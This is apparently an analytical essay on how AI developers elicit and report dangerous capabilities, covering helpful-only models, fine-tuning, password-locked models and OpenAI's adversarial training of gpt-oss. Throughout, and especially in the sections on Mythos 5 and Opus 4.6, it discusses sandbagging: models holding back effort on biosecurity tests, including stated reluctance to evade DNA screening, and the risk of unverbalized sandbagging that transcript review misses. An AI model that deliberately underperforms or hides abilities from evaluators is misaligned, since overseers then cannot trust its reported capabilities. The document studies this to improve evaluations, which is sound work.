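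For every benchmark in a report, they marked each applicable criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Usually two of them judged a benchmark separately and wrote down their reasons, then all three met to settle disagreements. Only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. They also invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalising the results.

Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, and 16 were at least partially satisfied by at least one. The accounts of individual benchmarks did much worse. No Anthropic account of a benchmark met more than 11 of the 23 applicable criteria, even partially, and no Google DeepMind account met more than 5 of 19. OpenAI's account met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biorisk questions.

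No report described its elicitation in enough detail to meet the criterion. Reed and colleagues quote OpenAI's acknowledgement in its o3 report that evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". Without details of the elicitation, readers can't judge how far above that bound the true capability might be. No report stated concretely what evidence would have led to a different conclusion, a complaint Stein-Perlman also made.

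STREAM measures disclosure, so a company could satisfy the elicitation criterion by precisely describing poor elicitation. A company may also have good reasons to withhold details that could help attackers or have commercial value. In such cases, Reed and colleagues suggest that the company share everything with an independent third party, which would publicly attest that the elicitation followed best practice. METR's review of the gpt-oss experiments came close to this, but its public account needed OpenAI's approval, so readers may reasonably give it less weight.

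The comparison covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks. It leaves out expert red-teaming and trials with human participants, which provided some of the most important evidence about Mythos 5. The reports are also old now, and its authors' overall impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time. A position paper from that spring, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), reviewed disclosures from the leading companies and reached a view similar to the comparison's. It found that companies rarely tested their models both with and without safety measures, and that their published results were often too vague to inform policy.

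### What each missing item would tell a reader

Fine-tuning would help show whether a model has an ability that prompts fail to bring out. Suppose a helpful-only model solves 20 percent of a set of exploit-writing tasks, and 22 percent after training on similar tasks. The small rise would be fairly good evidence that prompting had missed little. A rise to 60 percent would mean that the first score was a poor guide to what someone with access to the model's weights could achieve.

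Reporting the hours spent on elicitation would help with a different worry, that attackers will try harder than the testers did. Redwood Research treats this as a question of how the testers' labour and skill compare with the attackers', which readers can't judge without knowing how long the testers worked. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early review of OpenAI's policy, doubts that any small team, however skilled, can elicit everything that people on the internet will after release. It recommends setting thresholds with this in mind.

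The Financial Times report suggests that testing time can make a large difference. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. Some testers of o3 were to have less than a week. The two-month figure is one anonymous person's recollection, and newer tests are partly automated, so a week of testing may cover more than it used to. But reporting tester hours would at least show readers that the two models received very different amounts of attention.

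The term "expert hours" can also refer to the time human experts need for the task itself, which would help readers interpret a model's score. The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. Reporting how long the experts took would make the comparison more exact, since experts who average 40 percent in ten minutes might average 80 percent in a day.

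An elicitation scaling curve would show whether testers stopped too early. If a model solves 10 percent of tasks with one attempt each, 11 percent with ten and 11 percent with a hundred, more attempts will probably add little. If the figures are 10, 20 and 30 percent, the score was still rising when testing stopped. STREAM comes closest to requiring such a curve, with a criterion for reporting results under alternative testing conditions.

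A flat curve shows only that more of the plotted kind of effort did not raise the score. A hundred more attempts may add nothing where a debugger would add a great deal. The test itself can also hide an improvement. On a virology test that asked for a single correct answer, OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59 percent. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later required the models to identify every correct answer, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44. The easier format may have hidden the newer model's advantage, and it could also hide a gain from better elicitation.

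### Doubts about the demands

The most practical objection to fine-tuning tests is their cost. People familiar with them told the Financial Times that a company has to hire outside experts, build special data sets, and use its own engineers and computing power. The expense is easier to justify for a model near a threshold than for one far below it. Stein-Perlman himself accepts weak elicitation if the safety margin is large enough. But he says that core techniques such as fine-tuning can raise scores so much that a developer basically has to use them, and that the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and hard to predict. A developer therefore can't pick a margin and assume it covers that gap.

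OpenAI also has a point when it says there is no agreed recipe, since its critics don't agree on one either. The 2024 checklist made task-specific training optional, while Adler considers it the strongest form of testing. It is also hard to say how much training is appropriate, because training can teach a model a new skill as well as reveal one it already has. Redwood Research says that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. A developer can reduce the problem by making the training tasks less like the test, but a sandbagging model might then hold back only on the test.

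Better elicitation may also be the wrong priority if the tests are too easy. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted the biological tests in the companies' reports and found that question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Models soon reach the top of such benchmarks, and it is uncertain what a high score implies for real weapons work. If a model already outscores virologists, getting a few more correct answers from it does little to show whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Epoch AI suggests harder evaluations may be needed to reduce the uncertainty.

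Stein-Perlman ended his 2025 review with a more basic doubt. He did not expect evaluation results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or on their decisions about training and release. Some evidence counts against this view. Anthropic had just applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4, partly because of its test results, and Epoch AI considers that decision largely justified. AI Lab Watch records that within about three months, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and all four companies were relying on safeguards. They still maintained that the models would not substantially help states make bioweapons. The demand for stronger evidence is most relevant to this remaining claim of inability, because states are the attackers best able to match a company's testers.

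METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends earlier testing and better forecasting over more testing just before release, because a powerful model can endanger the public while the company is still developing it or using it internally. Earlier tests would still need good elicitation, since a company that underestimated a model at that stage might let its staff use it for months without adequate protections.

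## Does a helpful-only model show everything the model can do?

The critics' demands would matter less if a helpful-only model could do everything the released model can. For that, it would need to have the same skills as the released model and use them as fully on dangerous tasks as on harmless ones. Developers rarely publish tests of either condition.

### How developers make one

Anthropic doesn't make clear how it produces helpful-only models. In the Mythos 5 card, it describes them as having their harmlessness safeguards "trained away", but it also says it gave outside testers versions "without harmlessness training", which could mean a quite different procedure. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says only that a helpful-only version exists during training and has no safeguards.

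After a model has learned from large amounts of text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. The developer can make a helpful-only version by putting a second copy through the same stages without the refusal examples. But *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, the FAR.AI position paper, points out that developers may train for several goals at once. In that case, training never produces a version without safety training, and the developer has to make one specially. Repeating all the later training for a model that nobody will use is expensive, so a developer might stop early. The helpful-only copy would then lack whatever the released model learned afterwards. It could also be more capable than the released model, if learning to refuse had reduced the released model's skill.

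The cheaper procedure starts with a model that already refuses harmful requests and trains the refusals away, using examples of such requests paired with full answers. The model keeps most of what it learned before, but if the example answers are short or crude, it may learn to answer the same way. It may also remain reluctant about kinds of request that the examples don't cover.

A test on the helpful-only version supports a claim about the released model only if the developer allows for differences between the two models. Any skill that the released model has and the helpful-only version lacks is part of the missing gain *G*.

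### What changes when refusals go

FAR.AI measured the effect of the cheaper procedure on five of Meta's Llama 3 models, whose weights anyone can download. It fine-tuned each model on 55 harmful requests with detailed harmful answers, then gave the original and fine-tuned versions the same tests. One was WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The questions cover knowledge that could help with weapons, but they look harmless enough that models almost never refuse them. For another test, FAR.AI had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

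| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy, before → after | Refusals of open-ended questions, before → after | Accuracy on open-ended questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% → 23% | 74% → 8% | 15% → 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28% → 29% | 84% → 3% | 18% → 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% → 52% | 80% → 8% | 18% → 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% → 64% | 46% → 8% | 15% → 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% → 66% | 64% → 21% | 15% → 23% |

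Multiple-choice accuracy changed by at most two percentage points, or about eight questions, while refusals fell steeply. This is good evidence that a developer can remove most refusals without removing much of the model's knowledge.

The open-ended results are less reassuring. A model that stops refusing should get more questions right, but only Llama 3.3 70B did. The two smallest models each got about four fewer right, though four questions out of 39 could be noise. The automatic grader was also unreliable. It marked Llama 3.2 3B correct on 18 percent of the questions even though the model had refused 84 percent. FAR.AI puts little weight on these scores. Still, we would expect scores like these if training on 55 examples had led the small models to give poor answers to every question.

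FAR.AI had no access to helpful-only versions of the leading closed models, so it tested o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro only as released. On the multiple-choice questions, o1 and GPT-4o scored 70 to 75 percent, Claude 55 percent and Gemini 45 percent. On the open-ended questions, GPT-4o complied with half of the requests and the other three with only 10 to 15 percent. Someone who saw only the open-ended results might have thought o1 was about as limited as Gemini, even though o1's multiple-choice score showed far more knowledge of the chemistry.

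Testing only the released version can therefore work for questions that models don't refuse, but those questions mostly test recall. Evaluators can't make a long task, such as planning how to obtain a pathogen, look like a harmless multiple-choice question, so they still need a helpful-only version to test it.

Anthropic's influence-campaign tests also show why the helpful-only version is useful. The fully trained Opus 5 refused to take part, while its helpful-only version tried but, Anthropic reports, fell well short of being able to run a campaign on its own. The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored higher, in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls that result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and uses simulated people as targets. Still, testers who saw only refusals would have had no sign that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 might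 differ in ability.

### Mythos 5's untested stand-in

The Llama experiment compared models before and after a small amount of extra training. The difference between the two versions of Mythos 5 may be larger, because the helpful-only version also came from earlier in training. Anthropic called this earlier version representative without comparing the two. It also used the earlier version in its uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's work on a dangerous task.

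This matters most for the claim that Mythos 5 is below CB-2. Anthropic bases that claim on weaknesses in original ideas and strategic judgement, and much of its evidence for them comes from red-teaming and uplift trials with the earlier version. But two of the three strongest signs that the model might reach CB-2 came from the final version: the exercise in which general biologists beat specialists, and the virus-shell test. The earlier version may have been weaker, which would explain the difference. The different tasks could also explain it, even if the two versions were equally good, and the exercise with the final version did show some of the same weaknesses. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without a direct comparison.

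Anthropic checked whether refusals, deliberate mistakes or low effort had lowered the helpful-only version's results. It sampled 2,440 test transcripts, 1,700 from the helpful-only version's CB-1 tests and 740 from Mythos 5's AI research and cybersecurity tests. An older model, Mythos Preview, graded each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of these behaviors, and separately for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher then reviewed the grader's responses for every transcript that scored above 1 on the first scale or above 3 on the second.

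Nine transcripts met these criteria. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing a harmful or dual-use task, then decided to make a proper attempt. In two more, it was designing DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and evade DNA suppliers' screening, and it wrote in its reasoning that it would not try too hard to evade the screening. In the ninth, a model declined to cheat on a programming benchmark.

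Eight transcripts out of 1,700 is about one in 200, but the rate could be higher on individual tests. The two clearest cases came from a single test, and Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts were sampled from it. If it was 100, the model openly held back in 2 percent of attempts at that test. The count also includes only reluctance that the model stated and the grader noticed.

In the screening test, the helpful-only Mythos 5 designed workable DNA for only 2 of 10 pathogens. Opus 5 later managed 7, although Anthropic considered it the weaker model in this area. Reluctance probably doesn't explain Mythos 5's low score. According to Anthropic, every model tested got full marks for evading the screening and for ease of manufacture. The scores differed on whether the fragments would assemble properly, and Mythos 5 had expressed no reluctance about that. Full marks on evasion don't show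 that the model did its best, though. In one transcript, it submitted a design with a warning that modern screening tools would catch it. A design that was better at evasion would have scored no higher, so the score couldn't reflect anything the model had held back.

Another CB-1 result is harder to explain. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, slightly below the 0.81 and 0.82 of two earlier models. Anthropic attributes the lower score to shorter answers that skipped small steps the marking scheme rewards, not to any real loss of ability. The brevity may be a matter of style, or it may reflect reluctance to help. In an excerpt from the screening test, the helpful-only model decided to keep its practical advice "technical and brief" because the subject was sensitive. The same reluctance on the virology task would also have produced short answers with missing steps, though Anthropic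 reports no connection between the two cases and there may be none.

### How well Anthropic's reassurances hold up

Anthropic accepts that the reluctance adds some uncertainty but thinks it is unlikely to have had a significant effect, partly because the model's doubts didn't appear to make its work worse. Anthropic also ran about 1,450 automated investigations of each version's behaviour, which found few differences relevant to safety. One of the largest was that the helpful-only version would say that helping with misuse was wrong and then help anyway.

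This is decent evidence that the model seldom refused. It is weaker evidence about the quality of its answers, because we don't know how good they would have been without the reluctance. Anthropic points out that models also give up some evasion for ordinary technical reasons, since it conflicts with getting the fragments to assemble. This makes it hard to tell from reading the two submissions whether reluctance made them worse.

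Another reason is that the helpful-only version's answers openly describe the limitations of its work, so an expert would notice any hesitation and overcome it. I see no problem with this reasoning when a person is present, because a red-teamer who reads that a design won't beat modern screening can ask for one that will. In an automated test, nobody makes that follow-up request, so the model gets a lower score.

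Anthropic's best argument is that several of the most important tests for CB-2 involved harmless work. In one, biologists paired with Mythos 5 tried to protect rice from a fungus. A model has no moral reason to hold back on such a task, and Anthropic ran these tests on the final version. But the argument doesn't apply to the red-teaming and uplift trials, which provided much of the evidence of weakness. The issue matters less in practice for CB-1, because Anthropic already applies the stronger safeguards.

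### What reading transcripts can miss

Anthropic's earlier check of 1,000 Opus 4.6 transcripts, some from a helpful-only snapshot, worked similarly. A researcher reviewed the grader's responses whenever it gave a score above zero for sandbagging or at least 3 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

A clean sample of 1,000 transcripts is more informative about behaviour spread across many tasks than about behaviour confined to one. If 0.3 percent of all transcripts had contained open sandbagging, the sample would have had about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But suppose the sample contained five transcripts from each of 200 tasks, and the model sandbagged on only one task, with a one-in-five chance of doing so on each attempt. All five transcripts from that task would then have about a one-in-three chance of looking normal.

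The larger problem is that a model may hold back without writing about it. Anthropic therefore also looked for tasks on which scores fell during training, since a model that learned to sandbag partway through might do worse afterwards. It flagged a task if a fairly poor result from an earlier snapshot (the 30th percentile) was still better than a fairly good result from a later one (the 70th). Eight of about 200 tasks met this standard:

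- On three tasks related to CBRN weapons, the later snapshots were refusing. The helpful-only snapshot did not refuse and scored highly.
- Two AI research tasks were close to their maximum score and easy to cheat on, and even the worst snapshot did well.
- On one cybersecurity task, Anthropic blamed a quirk that appeared only when the model had less text to work with.
- On two other CBRN tasks, scores fell with very few refusals, and Anthropic didn't clearly understand why. A brief investigation suggested harmless variation in behaviour.

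The three tasks with refusals are the best support in these cards for using helpful-only models. Testing only the later ordinary snapshots would have given a low score on each, but the helpful-only snapshot showed that the ability was still there. The two unexplained tasks show the limits of the method, because the scores fell even though there were hardly any refusals to remove.

Anthropic warns that "sufficiently subtle unverbalized sandbagging could easily go undetected" by such an assessment. It thought that models at the time were unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes saying so, but expected this to become a larger concern with more capable models. thezvi doubts that anyone should rely on models to disclose that they are hiding something, and expects them to stop doing so just when the danger becomes serious. Mythos 5 lends some support to this worry. The reluctance of its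 helpful-only version was easy to find because the model stated it, but a model could be equally reluctant without saying so.

### Which kinds of underperformance go away

Redwood Research claims that helpful-only training removes widespread habits of underperformance, and there is good evidence that it does so for plain refusal. Refusals of dangerous open-ended questions fell to 8 percent or less in four of the five Llama models, and the helpful-only Opus 4.6 answered where the ordinary one refused. Some refusals can remain, though. The fifth Llama model, Llama 3.3 70B, still refused 21 percent of the questions.

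Holding back effort seems harder to train away than outright refusal. Mythos 5's helpful-only version would take on almost any task, but it sometimes held back on the screening test. Training against refusals may not penalise this, because an answer that is 80 percent as good as it could be still looks like compliance. To catch it, a trainer would need to know what the best answer was, which for dangerous biology often takes a specialist.

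The method protects least against sandbagging on only a few important tests. Fine-tuning the model on those specific tasks addresses that problem more directly. The checks on Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 found no deliberate sandbagging of this kind, but they would be most likely to miss it if the model's output didn't mention it.

### Comparing dangerous tasks with harmless ones

A developer could test for both lost skill and reluctance by pairing each dangerous task with a harmless one of equal difficulty. For example, it could pair a task about assembling DNA for a dangerous virus with one about assembling DNA for a harmless virus used in gene therapy. It would then run the final model on the harmless tasks and the helpful-only version on both sets.

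Suppose the final model solves 70 percent of the harmless tasks, and the helpful-only version solves 62 percent of them and 45 percent of the dangerous ones. The 8-point difference on the harmless tasks is skill the helpful-only version lacks. The further 17-point drop suggests that it performs below its ability when the subject is dangerous. A system card that reported only the 45 percent would understate the final model's ability by about 25 points. If the three scores were 70, 69 and 68 instead, the developer would have good evidence that the helpful-only version was an adequate substitute under those test conditions.

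The hard part is making the harmless and dangerous tasks equally difficult. Developers could have human experts attempt both sets, and equal success rates would suggest that the difficulty matches. Without a good match, a gap between a model's scores on the two sets is difficult to interpret. For example, thezvi found it suspicious that Opus 4.6 had improved on harmless biology tests, scoring 60 percent on a creative one where Opus 4.5 scored 52, while showing little progress on the dangerous tests. That could be a sign of sandbagging. But Anthropic had already said that its automated tests for the higher biological threshold were largely saturated, so scores on them had little room to rise.

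Matching would not catch a model that deliberately failed the harmless tasks too, perhaps because it had worked out what they were for. To look for this, Anthropic weakened the internal signals that Opus 4.6 uses to recognise tests, and found no evidence of sandbagging on LAB-Bench, a set of ordinary biology questions. The result is preliminary and doesn't cover the dangerous-capability tests themselves.

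For Mythos 5, Anthropic could have done half of the comparison without new tasks. It had already run the final model on the RNA-design and virus-shell tests, which were harmless. Running the helpful-only version under the same conditions would have shown directly whether that version was weaker.

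## Does prompting reach what task-specific fine-tuning reaches?

A model that has stopped refusing may still perform below its ability, however carefully testers prompt it. Fine-tuning it on the specific task can help show how far below. Researchers have tried this on small models in which they had hidden a skill, and OpenAI has fine-tuned one of its own models as an attacker might.

### How fine-tuning draws out a skill

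The model trains on one set of tasks and the tester measures its score on another, so a higher score can't come from memorised answers.

In supervised fine-tuning, the tester supplies good solutions to the training tasks, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like them. This requires someone who can do the task well. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The grader only has to recognise good work, but the model has to succeed occasionally, or there is nothing to reward.

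For either method to remove underperformance, the model has to underperform on the training tasks too, and the training signal has to penalise it. Redwood Research describes several ways this can fail. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly splits them into five training tasks and five test tasks. One of the test tasks is colluding with another AI, and the model hides only that ability. It does its best on all five training tasks, so training has nothing to correct. With hundreds of tasks, the training set would probably include some that involve collusion, but developers rarely have that many.

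A model may also distinguish human demonstrations from its own writing. It could then imitate the demonstrations during training but hold back again in the test, where it writes every word itself. Redwood Research suggests splicing human text into the model's own answers at irregular points, so the model can't predict whose words come next. Another option is RL, in which the model writes everything.

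Fine-tuning gives a poor training signal when the people providing demonstrations or grades aren't skilled enough. If a chemist's demonstration is worse than what the model could do, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give the worse answer. If graders can't tell the model's best work from its second best, RL rewards both equally. People can partly make up for this with extra effort, such as spending a week judging something that an AI produced in five minutes. Redwood Research therefore thinks that models better than people across the board might cause this problem only once they are far better. But it warns that a model weaker than people overall may still beat them at particular tasks, such as identifying who runs an anonymous account from its writing style. Such a model may also do worse by copying human methods than by using its own, as may have been the case for the RE-Bench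 agents.

### Password-locked models

Experimenters need a model whose true ability they already know to measure how well fine-tuning works. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models by hiding skills in them (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024).

For programming, the researchers took a capable model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and trained it to write good programs when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, it was trained to imitate the poor programs of a much weaker model, which hid its skill. They did the same for mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Then they tried to recover the hidden skill without using the password, treating the model's score with the password as the ceiling.

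With good demonstrations, very little training was enough. On tasks with long answers, training on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a whole program. Demonstrations never brought the model up to its ceiling at explaining errors, probably because it couldn't imitate them well.

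Training on one subject usually recovered performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. But training on a subject in which the model had never underperformed did little for the subjects in which it had. This illustrates why the model has to underperform on the training tasks for training to recover its performance in other subjects.

Poor demonstrations worked less well. When they came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its full ability, and adding more demonstrations did not bring it up to that level. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which they say used fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

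They also tried RL without good demonstrations, scoring each attempt 1 if correct and 0 if not. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions, trained on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times, for 32,000 attempts in all. RL recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining errors. It did badly in mathematics when the model was imitating a very weak mathematician, because the model then rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

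A skill hidden by brief fine-tuning may be unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with tiny models trained with the password behaviour from the start. Recovering the skill took two to four times as much data, though still a small amount. They also point out that a real model might hide a skill for more complicated reasons, or hide it so completely that RL has no successes to reinforce.

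The experiment shows that a small fine-tuning run can uncover a large hidden skill. It is much weaker evidence about prompting. The locked models did badly with ordinary prompts because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained them to. The team made no special effort to make them resist jailbreaks, so a clever prompt might have unlocked them too.

### Newer ways to unlock a model

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues tested elicitation methods on models that researchers had made to sandbag. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the main result was that fine-tuning recovered the hidden abilities, while adding a fixed signal to the model's internal activity did not.

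Le and colleagues' own method, grafting, matches fine-tuning without further training. It sets one component of the model's internal activity close to its value in an honest reference. In tests on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it recovered 94 to 101 percent of the gap between the sandbagged score and the honest one. If a model scored 30 percent when sandbagging and 70 percent when honest, recovering 94 percent of the gap would raise its score to about 68 percent.

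Grafting could be useful to developers because the setting that unlocks a model doesn't depend on what the model is hiding. Le and colleagues found the setting using grade-school science questions, and it then recovered hazardous knowledge the model had withheld. However, the setting did depend on how the model had come to sandbag, and prompting, fine-tuning and RL each produced a different internal signature. Testers who suspected a released model of sandbagging wouldn't know which signature to look for, and they might not have an honest version to use as the reference.

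Fine-tuning is still the usual standard of comparison. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted method and a strong one. The paper also compares its own technique with two kinds of prompting: showing the model five worked examples, and writing the opening words of its answer.

All these experiments use models that researchers deliberately made to underperform. But a developer whose model is probably not sandbagging wants to know how many points fine-tuning would add to the score of a well-prompted helpful-only version.

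### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

The best public evidence on that question comes from OpenAI. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity before the company published the model's weights. Adler wanted every leading company to test its models this way.

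Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing time, who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, they used the same RL system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

They first made a helpful-only version by adding a stage of RL that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero while preserving the model's scores on general benchmarks. They report this version's results alongside those of the versions with specialist training.

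For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it a mix of public and private biology questions. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, so OpenAI had its stronger model o3 insert mistakes into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a message to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on high-school, college and uncategorised challenges, giving it a command line with hacking tools installed, and kept the professional-level challenges for the test. They also blocked the model from websites containing solutions.

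The biology training raised scores substantially on many tests. On long-form questions about making biological weapons, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model scored higher than the human experts. But Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to removing refusals and to the browser, so a helpful-only version with a good browser would probably have achieved much of the same improvement. The table combines their results with expert scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

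| Biology test | Human expert score | gpt-oss after biology training |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on making biological weapons | About 20% | Above the experts; below o3 |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (most common expert answer) | Between the two expert scores; about level with o3 |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in published protocols | 42% (median) | Below the experts and o3 |
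| TroubleshootingBench, finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts and o3 |

The two documents report slightly different results on tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues put the trained model one point ahead of o3, while the model card ranks o3 first. The tests used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and a difference this small is weak evidence that either model is better.

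Cybersecurity gives a cleaner comparison because the original model never refused those tasks and browsing hardly helped. Any gain would have come mainly from the specialist training, and there was very little. The trained model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it scored three points below o3. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's successful solutions did no better. No model, with or without the specialist training, could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided.

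Wallace and colleagues explain this by looking at how the model failed. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, and gave up too soon on promising approaches. These weaknesses affect long tasks of any kind, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on long tasks before the experiment.

This is good evidence for the developers' side, though it shouldn't be relied on too heavily. A company with a very strong training system tried to improve a model's cybersecurity performance beyond what prompting had achieved, and gained almost nothing. But the training may have failed to draw out abilities the model has. Wallace and colleagues say that their data sets were fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The model also practised on easier challenges than those in the test. On the simulated networks, where every unaided score was zero, the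 model could have improved a good deal without completing an attack.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to models released in 2026. A model that manages its time and tools well may fail for a different reason, such as not knowing a particular attack method. Training on cybersecurity tasks could then help that model far more than it helped gpt-oss. Finding out would require repeating the experiment on a newer model.

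### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI showed a draft of the method to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang before finishing the work. OpenAI says that the three made 22 recommendations in total and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent.

The review improved the elicitation. METR had recommended training on material closer to ProtocolQA, because that was the only one of the four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI responded by adding the protocols with deliberate mistakes. It also checked how many failures were refusals, and built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that don't appear online. It declined to rerun every test with a scaffold that generates several answers and picks the best, because it expected little further gain.

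Under OpenAI's rules for the review, METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make in 14 business days with data it could obtain. These rules would have excluded a large effort to collect new expert demonstrations, even though Wallace and colleagues list limited data as a weakness of the study.

METR considers five of its six urgent recommendations implemented. It considers the sixth, to set clear criteria for rating a model High, only partially addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them or explain how it chose them.

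The gpt-oss study therefore gives an unusually good estimate of what a determined attacker could get from the model, *S* + *G*, but there is no published *T* to compare it with. OpenAI offers o3 as a substitute, because it had judged o3 to be below High and gpt-oss mostly scored lower than o3. This substitute works only if readers accept the judgement about o3, which Stein-Perlman had criticised two months earlier for lacking any stated standard.

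OpenAI also argued that publishing gpt-oss would add little risk because other open models were nearly as capable in biology. Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same specialist training, so they probably underestimated the models' capabilities, which strengthens the argument. They also warn against relying on such comparisons for long, because a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

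### Eliciting a skill or teaching it

A model that scores higher after fine-tuning may already have had the skill, or the training may have taught it something new. To tell these cases apart, Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a skill if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the skill itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

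Whether training reveals a skill or creates it matters more for some of a developer's claims than for others. Someone who has stolen the weights can use the skill either way, so the risk from theft depends on how much the training costs. But if the developer is worried that the model is hiding something, only skills it had before the training count. A large gain on a hacking test after training on thousands of expert solutions means stolen weights could be more dangerous, but it may not be evidence that the model was sandbagging.

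Researchers have tried to tell whether fine-tuning teaches a model a new skill or draws out one it already has by measuring how little training a given improvement takes. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, limits how many of a model's parameters can change. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a model fresh from its initial training and a fully fine-tuned one. Adjusting between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. If full fine-tuning raised a score from 40 to 80 percent, for example, the smaller change could raise it to as much as 60 and the larger one to 78. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 10,000 is about one in 800,000. So small a change seems unlikely to contain a whole new skill, so most of the skill was presumably there already.

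*LIMO* (2025) proposes that a few hundred carefully chosen training examples can bring out complex mathematical reasoning if the model already has the knowledge it needs.

The number of examples is a crude measure, because one example can tell a model much more than another. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information that a model absorbs in bits. The more surprised a model is by the right answer, the more bits that answer costs. If the model gives it a probability of one half, the cost is 1 bit, and at 93 percent the cost is about 0.1. Excess description length (EDL) is

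EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

where ℓᵢ is the cost of the *i*-th training answer just before the model trains on it, *n* is the number of training examples, and *L* is the average cost of an answer to a new question once training is over. The formula adds up how much worse the model was during training than at the end.

For example, suppose two models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, so encoding each answer takes 1 bit, and both finish at 0.1 bits per answer. The first model reaches 0.1 bits after only four examples. Encoding all 1,000 answers takes 103.6 bits, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 3.6 bits. The second model improves steadily over all 1,000 examples, so encoding the answers takes about 550 bits, which leaves an EDL of about 450. The two models' scores match both before and after training, but the first model almost certainly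 already contained the knowledge it needed and only had to learn what the task was.

*Bits That Count*, a follow-up with experiments on real models, finds that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. The tasks included arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

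It would be useful for a developer to report in a system card that its fine-tuned model gained 15 points, and whether that gain took 5 bits or 50,000. But Donoway and colleagues define the measure for supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's RL runs. They also show that learning the answer format produces a quick early improvement, separate from any gain in skill. And a skill that matters only for rare questions adds little to the total, even though those questions may be the dangerous ones.

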